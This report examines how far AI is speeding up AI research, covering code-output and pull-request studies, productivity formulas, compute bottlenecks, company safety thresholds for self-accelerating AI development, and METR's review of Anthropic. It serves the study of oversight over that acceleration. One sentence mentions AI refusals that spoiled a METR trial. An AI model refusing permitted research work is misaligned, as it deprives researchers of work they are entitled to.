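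The estimate would be too low if AI also sped up the rest of the job. If that work became 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. The count of contributors could bias the result either way. If salespeople started merging a little code, they would lower the average output per contributor and hide part of the gain. If occasional contributors stopped coding, the average would rise without anyone working faster. Kwa thinks such changes are unlikely to matter much, while Rush is less sure.

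### Pull requests at a company that aimed to double them

A pull request is a somewhat better unit than a line of code, because it usually contains a complete change that someone wants merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

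Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in January–April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3-fold, so a change in staff doesn't explain the increase. But the baseline is historical, so the 2.09x also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the year. Some developers were already using Cursor in early 2025.

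To isolate AI's effect, He's team compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If the new target led everyone to submit 10% more pull requests in a given month, the subtraction would remove that 10%. They estimate that output rises about 12% when a developer starts using AI and rises further as they use it more, for a total of 1.46x at the level of use in April 2026.

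The 1.46x could be too low, because when a better model makes all AI users faster in the same month, the subtraction can remove some of that gain as if it were a company-wide trend. It could also be too high, because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and productive ones may use it more because they have more to do. Estimates averaged over all the months after adoption range from 1.14x to 1.42x depending on the statistical method, and the lowest are not clearly distinguishable from no effect.

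Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a public target gives people a reason to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewing the code became the harder part. The company's number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but gradual damage to the codebase could take longer to appear.

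By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, yet each developer submitted only about twice as many as before. This supports Redwood Research's warning about inferring a speedup from the share of code that AI writes. Pull requests also cover only the coding part of a job. If coding is half of the job, even a true doubling of coding productivity gives an overall uplift of about 1.4x under Kwa's formula.

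The company was a favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects. After adopting AI, developers submitted 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, though the latter figure is statistically uncertain. An AI laboratory with mostly recent code might see results closer to those in the newer repositories, but the study did not cover AI research.

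### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the output of more than 100,000 developers with public projects on GitHub, from lines of code to software releases. It covers three kinds of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; interactive agents, which work alongside a developer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and return a finished pull request.

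Demirer and colleagues compare each developer's weekly output after adopting a tool with that developer's average over the 11 weeks before. They then subtract the corresponding change for a similar developer who never adopted the tool, measured in the same calendar weeks one year earlier. They use the earlier year because many developers now use AI privately, which would contaminate a control group from the same year. The controls for people who adopted agents in 2025 were working in 2024, when autocomplete and chatbots were already common, so MIT Sloan's description of the controls as "developers who didn't use AI" is slightly too simple.

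| Output | Interactive agents alone | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 2.9x | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.1x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.3x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.2x | 1.3x |

The often-quoted 180% increase in coding activity refers to commits. It is the sum of separate estimates for the three kinds of tool (36%, 109% and 34%), which come from different groups of developers, so the researchers didn't observe a rise of that size in any one group.

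Developers often adopt a tool just when they are about to work more, which would inflate the tool's measured effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two tools that don't use AI. They found no lasting rise in commits after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, but a 23% rise after developers started using Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if this timing explained the whole 23%, most of the effect of interactive agents on commits would remain.

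Lines of code rose 8.4x with interactive agents, close to Anthropic's 8x, but releases rose only 20%. Wordier code could explain part of the difference between lines and commits, but not why releases rose so much less than pull requests. Demirer and colleagues think the main cause is that people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes.

The two figures for code aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's is a ratio of totals, while Demirer and colleagues average the percentage changes of individual developers. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total output rises only 11%. Gains on GitHub were largest among the least active developers, so the increase in total lines there was probably well below 8.4x. Releases may also lag behind code by months, and a single release can contain more than it used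 to.

The gains are even harder to find after release. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are worse or people don't have time for more apps, and the data can't show which. This evidence is less relevant to AI research, because a company can benefit from a better training method it finds even if nobody else ever sees it.

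Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the code coming into each stage and the human work needed there. Kwa rules out values below 0.5 for Anthropic. Putting 0.25 into his formulas gives an uplift of about 2.5x, but only if researchers write code about 270 times as fast and spend 1.5% of their time on it, which is hard to believe. The two elasticities measure somewhat different things, and Demirer and colleagues fitted theirs to autocomplete alone. Still, if research at Anthropic has similar bottlenecks, much of the additional code can't be equivalent to the old code, and the uplift is lower than Kwa's formulas suggest. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers divide their time now and how they did before AI, and a sample of merged code for outside engineers to compare with code from 2024.

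## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

A progress multiplier is usually smaller than the researcher uplift behind it, because experiments need computing power and AI gives little help with some steps of a project. Researchers disagree about the size of the gap because they differ on how well faster work can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the total speedup when only part of a job becomes faster:

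Total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four for coding, two for planning and interpreting results, and four for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 weeks, a speedup of 1.43x. Even if coding took no time, the other six weeks would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 1.67x.

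A large speedup on one task can add little to the speed of a whole project. In Anthropic's training-code task, each new model speeds up a small training program. The speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. Suppose one of the four weeks of waiting in the ten-week project is spent running code that AI can speed up this much. At 3x, the project takes 9.3 weeks, a speedup of 1.07x. At 52x, it takes 9.0 weeks, a speedup of 1.11x, so the 17-fold improvement on the task saves only about two more days.

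Most real training code probably can't be sped up this much. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make Anthropic's program four times as fast, so the starting version must leave a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have usually already found the easy gains in code that a company runs every day.

Amdahl's law can also underestimate the overall speedup, because it assumes that people keep their old mix of tasks. Measures of uplift on old tasks make the same assumption. A researcher who can code very quickly might build a careful small-scale test instead of running a large experiment, replacing some compute with her own labour.

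### Greenblatt's formula

Greenblatt allows for this replacement with a Cobb–Douglas function, the type of formula that Kwa used for code and other work:

R&D multiplier = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

The R&D multiplier is how many times faster a company finds better methods. It equals uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45, where uplift is how many times faster staff work and compute is the factor by which compute for experiments grows. The exponents add up to 1 on the assumption that research would go X times as fast if staff worked X times as fast and had X times the compute. If compute stays the same, the compute factor is 1. Kwa's uplift of 2.83x, which he inferred from Anthropic's code output, then gives an R&D multiplier of 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77x. A multiplier of 2x requires an uplift of about 3.5x.

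Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs. Faster researchers speed up only the methods, so the progress multiplier is ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓ ≈ 1.5x. Anthropic's safety threshold is a doubling of overall progress, which takes an uplift of about 5.3x under Greenblatt's assumptions, although Kwa uses 3.5x.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible.

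| Exponent for labour | R&D multiplier at 2.83x uplift | Progress multiplier at 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed for 2x R&D | Uplift needed for 2x progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 1.2x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.8x | 1.5x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 1.7x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and the evidence for them is thin. One way to check them is against company spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) explains that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for its research, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, an uplift of 2.83x gives an R&D multiplier of only 1.4x, and a multiplier of 2x takes an uplift of 8x. One third is probably too low for Greenblatt's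 formula, though, because salaries buy more people, while his formula is about the same people working faster, which is worth more.

Other forecasters use quite different values. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only input, partly to keep the model simple, so faster researchers would add nothing. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the 4x uplift its survey found with Mythos Preview, or roughly 40x. In Greenblatt's formula, this implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts that a true 40x uplift would only double progress, and suspects that Anthropic doesn't regard the 4x figure as a literal measure of uplift.

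The formula also shows why a company's research can accelerate much more than its R&D multiplier suggests. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself raises research input about 1.6-fold a year (3^0.45). If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5x, research input would be about 5.1 times as large, but AI would account for only a factor of two. The formula leaves out the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find, so a fivefold research input may not keep producing fivefold progress.

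### Faster researchers or more of them

Greenblatt's formula uses serial uplift, which means the same staff working faster. The same amount of parallel uplift, which means having more staff, speeds up progress less, partly because additional people duplicate each other's work. Economic models, such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), represent this loss with an exponent below 1, so doubling parallel effort less than doubles progress.

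In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use an exponent of about 0.7 to convert extra researchers into an equivalent increase in speed when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers. Five times the staff is then roughly equivalent to the original staff working 3.1 times as fast (5^0.7). With compute fixed, this gives an R&D multiplier of about 1.9x, compared with 2.4x if the original staff worked five times as fast.

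The loss is larger for the large AI workforces that some forecasters expect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would make the automated workforce 100 times as large. Greenblatt and Lifland use an exponent of 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers. With that exponent, having 100 times as many workers is equivalent to a fourfold increase in speed, which gives an R&D multiplier of about 2.1x. AI workers might also become faster and more skilled, which would raise the multiplier.

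### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to argue that fully automated research would be much faster than today's, even without more compute. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
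| Skill | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | Everyone world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. He argues that if losing this much labour slows research at least tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. His best guess is a 20x speedup.

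The argument depends on gains and losses being symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves give several reasons why this might not hold. A week is too short to get started on many projects, so SlowCorp may do worse than its lack of time alone would suggest. SlowCorp also loses the best researchers, who may matter most, whereas AutomatedCorp only gets more of them.

A more serious objection is that NormalCorp may already have about the right balance of labour and compute. A farm with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land hardly helps. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Greenblatt's formula fixes it at 1, so making labour 100 times as effective speeds up research by 12.6x, and making it 100 times less effective slows research by the same factor. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same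 starting weights, the speedup would be only 2.2x, while the slowdown would be about 55x. So SlowCorp could achieve very little, as intuition suggests, even if AutomatedCorp were only about twice as fast as NormalCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, so the current balance is unlikely to be special. They also imagine aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than humans. Today's human companies would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, who could wrongly conclude that faster labour would hardly help.

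But the largest models also became much larger over the same years, so the number of experiments close to their size may have grown very little. If so, and if those are the experiments that matter, the history shows little about how research copes with a different balance of people and chips. Companies have also organised themselves around their present mix of the two. SlowCorp would suffer from having a different mix as well as from having less labour, so its losses overstate what AutomatedCorp would gain. The thought experiment is a good reason to question confident claims that compute will stop any acceleration, but the tenfold estimate is still a guess about hypothetical companies.

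### Evidence on the compute bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, this suggests that compute can replace labour fairly easily. Whitfill and Wu fitted the following equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year:

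ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The first estimate of the elasticity σ was 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. In a second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and compute matters only through the number of such experiments it allows. The estimate of σ in this model was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that additional labour is useless without more large experiments. The results differ because computation became cheaper while the largest models grew so fast that each large experiment became more expensive.

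The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of R&D compute and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may have changed. The assumption is a particular problem for the second model because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and the model is supposed to show how that number affects research.

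Better evidence for a bottleneck comes from how much new methods help models of different sizes. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that new methods reduced the compute needed for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Much of the benefit of better methods may therefore depend on ever larger training runs. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies kept building large models. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small ones.

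Eth and Davidson argue in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, automated research could keep accelerating even as new ideas become harder to find. They accept that limited compute and long training runs would slow this acceleration, but don't think these would necessarily stop it.

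The dispute matters less for today's multipliers than for full automation. At an uplift of 2.83x, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers the R&D multiplier only from 1.77x to about 1.55x. The gap widens quickly at higher uplifts. At the same elasticity, doubling R&D takes an uplift of 11x instead of 3.5x, and no amount of labour could raise the multiplier above 2.2x without more compute.

### Measuring the feedback loop

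Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask when the feedback loop between better AI and faster research would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and break the loop into three links:

1. How much a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when a model of the same ability takes half the compute to train.
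2. How much better AI raises research effort, which combines the work of people and AI with experiment compute.
3. How much greater algorithmic efficiency improves AI.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three numbers is more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the first number 1. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Based on past models, the third number is about 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI.

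The second link therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by about 15%. That would eventually raise efficiency by 15%, which adds another point (0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a 4x uplift, which works out to about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09). At that rate, each additional point eventually leads to only about 0.6 of another, so the gains shrink with every round.

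The 9% is probably too high, because the 4x comes from a survey and measures people's output rather than research effort as a whole. Greenblatt's formula converts the 4x to an R&D multiplier of about 2.1x, or about 5% per point. But the 9% and 5% are averages over 16 points, and AI's usefulness has been growing. If uplift had doubled over only the last four points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point before applying Greenblatt's formula and about 10% after.

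The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. Using this estimate in the first link lowers the threshold from their 9% to about 7%, still above the 5% from Greenblatt's formula. The evidence weakly favours the view that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself. In a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

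A separate calculation also suggests that the loop is still weak. Cunningham and colleagues show that multiplying two numbers gives an estimate of the second link. The first is the percentage increase in inference compute (the compute that runs AI models) that is worth as much as a one-point gain in ability, which older studies put at 15–30%. The second is the share of R&D spending that goes into running AI for research. Even if the first number is 30%, the second would have to be about half for the link to reach 0.15. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. It may be rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

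Running more AI may not help for long, though. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training code people had already optimised heavily. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup.

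Progress could also accelerate for a while and then slow down. If AI improves only one of two necessary parts of training, the other part eventually uses most of the compute, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

AI companies could provide most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide R&D spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. They also want companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would be direct evidence about the exponents in Greenblatt's formula.

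A company could get stronger evidence from an experiment that randomly gives its research teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compares their progress. This would be expensive with human staff, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. Every team could keep its AI tools, which avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. However, the experiment would measure the value of additional AI, not how fast the teams would work without any.

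## Using past progress as the baseline

Companies and outside researchers often compare a company's current pace of research with its earlier pace and credit AI with some or all of the difference. This historical baseline comes from records and covers the whole company. But funding, staff, computing power and research methods also change over the years, and each can speed up progress.

### Splitting a doubled pace

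Suppose a company's models gained 10 points on some index of ability in 2024 and 20 points in 2026. Between those years the company began to expand its computing power at a faster rate, hired more researchers, found a better way to train models and started using AI in its research. If someone knew the effect of each change, the doubling might split like this:

| Cause | Effect on pace | Share of the doubling |
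|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in computing power | 1.20x | 26% |
| More staff | 1.10x | 14% |
| A new training method | 1.15x | 20% |
| AI used in research | 1.32x | 40% |
| All four together | 2x | 100% |

The effects multiply, so AI sped up progress by a factor of 2/(1.20 × 1.10 × 1.15) ≈ 1.32. A company that credited AI with the whole change would report a factor of 2.

Each share in the last column is the logarithm of the effect divided by the logarithm of 2. Two other calculations are just as reasonable. Without AI, the company would have gained 15.2 points in 2026, so AI accounts for 4.8 of the 10 additional points, or 48%. But if the company had received the same AI in 2024 and nothing else had changed, it would have gained only 3.2 more points, or 32% of the additional 10. A claim that AI caused 40% of an acceleration is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the formula.

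Growth that was already under way doesn't belong in the table. If computing power triples every year and each tripling adds six points, that growth adds six points in both years, so it isn't the reason 2026 was faster.

Even a careful split can understate AI's effect. The company may already have used some AI in 2024. If that AI made its research 1.1 times as fast, the AI of 2026 makes research about 1.45 times as fast as it would be without AI. Research may also have become harder, because people tend to find the easiest improvements first. If the staff, chips and methods of 2024 would have yielded only 8 points in 2026, AI must have made up for that loss, so its effect was about 1.65x.

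Nobody knows these factors. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track their research headcount, how they allocate their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, all of which they consider fairly easy to record. These records would show which inputs grew faster than before. Estimating how much each input contributed to progress would still require a model, such as Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute.

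### What the companies' thresholds compare

Three leading AI companies use a change in the pace of progress as a warning level in their safety policies. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is due to AI, which it described in July 2026 as "our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The doubling is relative to past progress, but judging whether it is due to AI also requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

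This threshold can be read in two ways. Suppose a company moves twice as fast as it used to, and would have moved 1.2 times as fast without AI. If the threshold means that the pace has doubled and AI is the main cause, the company has crossed it. If AI itself has to double the pace, the company is still below the threshold, because AI has multiplied the pace by only 2/1.2, or about 1.67.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines two levels of AI self-improvement, both relative to 2024. A model reaches the "High" level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One way to reach the "Critical" level is for a model to produce a generational improvement, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.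 The "High" level measures help to individual researchers, while this version of the "Critical" level measures the rate of progress, which must be 5x faster. Fixing the year prevents the baseline from rising as AI tools improve, but OpenAI would still have to separate the model's contribution from that of the chips and staff it has added since 2024.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes a level at which AI has sped up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than its historical rate. It doesn't give a number for "substantially". Google DeepMind could describe 1.4x or 3x as substantial, so outsiders would find it hard to prove that the company had reached this level.

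A threshold that requires a sustained change can also give a late warning. A company needs several new models, which take several months to release, to tell a faster trend from one unusually good model. By then it may have been progressing at the faster pace for most of a year.

### Anthropic's case that it was below the threshold

Anthropic uses AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to check whether the pace of its models' improvement has changed. It fits a line to the models' scores over time and compares the slope before and after a chosen date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that the company's models had begun to improve faster. According to an extract that andsoitis posted on Hacker News, Anthropic attributed this to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the models available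 at the time.

Tracing individual advances works best when a few large discoveries explain most of the change. It is more likely to miss AI's effect when hundreds of employees each save a few hours a week, since no single discovery depends on that help. AI-written code might also let a researcher make an advance two months sooner, and the researcher would still truthfully describe it as a human idea. Outsiders can't judge how much either problem matters without knowing which advances Anthropic meant.

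The slope is also unreliable when it depends on one model, because a single high score could reflect either faster progress or a one-time jump. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to eight earlier models and found a rise of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, and Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point above it. Mythos Preview came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and the old trend would have added about 2.3 points in that time. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, the gain was 8.1 points, or 3.6 times the old pace. But if the next model had come a year after Opus 4.6 and still scored 5.8 points above the line, the pace would have been only 1.4 times the old one.

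Anthropic rated several later models by comparing them with its other models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not surpass the company's most capable one. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and did not cross the acceleration threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, found the comparison reasonable but complained that Anthropic was relying on impressions because models had already reached the top scores on the tests of autonomous work.

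Before METR's first review, Anthropic showed it some non-public results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

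By August, Anthropic's public and private statements differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same risk report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

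In July, a few weeks before these statements, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told TIME that the company could see acceleration throughout the organisation but had no way to measure the total, according to Kilo. The later estimate of just under two is too uncertain to establish which side of a threshold of two the company is on.

Anthropic's published estimates kept rising. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the estimate was at least 1.5x in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in a system card for a Claude Haiku model. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR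 went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### METR's assessment from inside the company

METR published its broader assessment on the same day as that review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output and AI use. According to thezvi, they also saw which employees Anthropic credited with particular advances.

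METR's main estimate was that AECI scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

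Much of the evidence for a lasting change came from models that outsiders couldn't test. According to thezvi, the released models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made that explanation hard to defend.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team about the estimate.

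METR then estimated how much of the change was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR called this attribution substantially uncertain, and it rests on judgement rather than an experiment.

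If "80% due to AI" means that AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, AI's multiplier is the present pace divided by what the pace would be without AI. If the present pace is twice the old one, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so the multiplier is 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67x. The table gives the multiplier for METR's range of paces, assuming that AI caused either 80% or half of the increase.

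| Present pace compared with the earlier period | AI caused half of the increase | AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.13x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 1.50x | 2.14x |

On these assumptions, AI itself doubled Anthropic's pace only in the bottom right corner. Cotra could therefore be right that Anthropic had crossed its threshold if AI only has to account for most of the doubling, but wrong if it has to account for all of it. The multipliers compare today's AI with the AI Anthropic used in 2024 and 2025, so multipliers relative to no AI are somewhat higher.

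According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, which gives some reason to think METR did not simply find what it expected. But few outsiders can check the result. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence allowed more than one interpretation. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

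### What the public trends show

Outsiders can apply the same method to released models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd considers an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest sign of acceleration. He uses the ECI, an index that combined 37 benchmarks at the time. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

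This earlier change is a reason not to credit AI with every acceleration, because progress almost doubled in speed when AI did little research work. Anthropic reports that before February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. The new reasoning models are a likelier cause, although their developers used AI to generate and grade training material. If a change in training methods could nearly double the pace in 2024, another could have contributed to the acceleration after October 2025.

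The public trend has been roughly steady since 2024. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, scores have risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, only slightly faster, even though AI companies gave far more of their work to AI over that period.

Anthropic's progress could have sped up even if the public frontier advanced at a steady pace. The frontier is the best released model from any company, so a company that starts behind can improve quickly for a while without moving it. Anthropic's newest internal models are also missing from the public data. The public index is therefore a poor test of METR's finding, but for the same reasons, the 1.9x figure can't be applied to the whole field.

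Another common measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before, which is 7/4 = 1.75 times as fast. Within the faster period, its three example models went from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, a factor of about 22, and then to 12 hours a year after that, a factor of 8. Three models are too few to show a slowdown, but they don't support the idea that AI's growing role made the trend even steeper over those two years.

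Algorithmic efficiency has the advantage of excluding the effect of larger training runs, but estimates of its past growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year. If efficiency had been growing threefold a year, doubling the pace would raise that to ninefold, since two years of tripling give a factor of nine. This increase is smaller than the difference between the threefold and tenfold estimates, so researchers who used one method for the past and another for the present could find a doubling even if the pace had not changed.

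The same disagreement can determine whether a model predicts accelerating progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the returns to research with a number r, where doubling the research input multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, improvements can lead to ever faster improvements. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, estimates of threefold, tenfold and 1.5-fold yearly growth in efficiency give r values of 1, 2.1 and about 0.4, respectively.

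Todd also looks for indirect signs in markets. If algorithms improve quickly compared with the supply of chips, each chip can do more valuable work, so the price of using it should rise. He thinks prices may have started rising, but high customer demand would also raise them, even if research had not sped up. AI revenue also seemed to be growing faster, mostly because of Anthropic, though Todd thought Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. In spring 2026, he concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

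### Naam's doubts, and some replies

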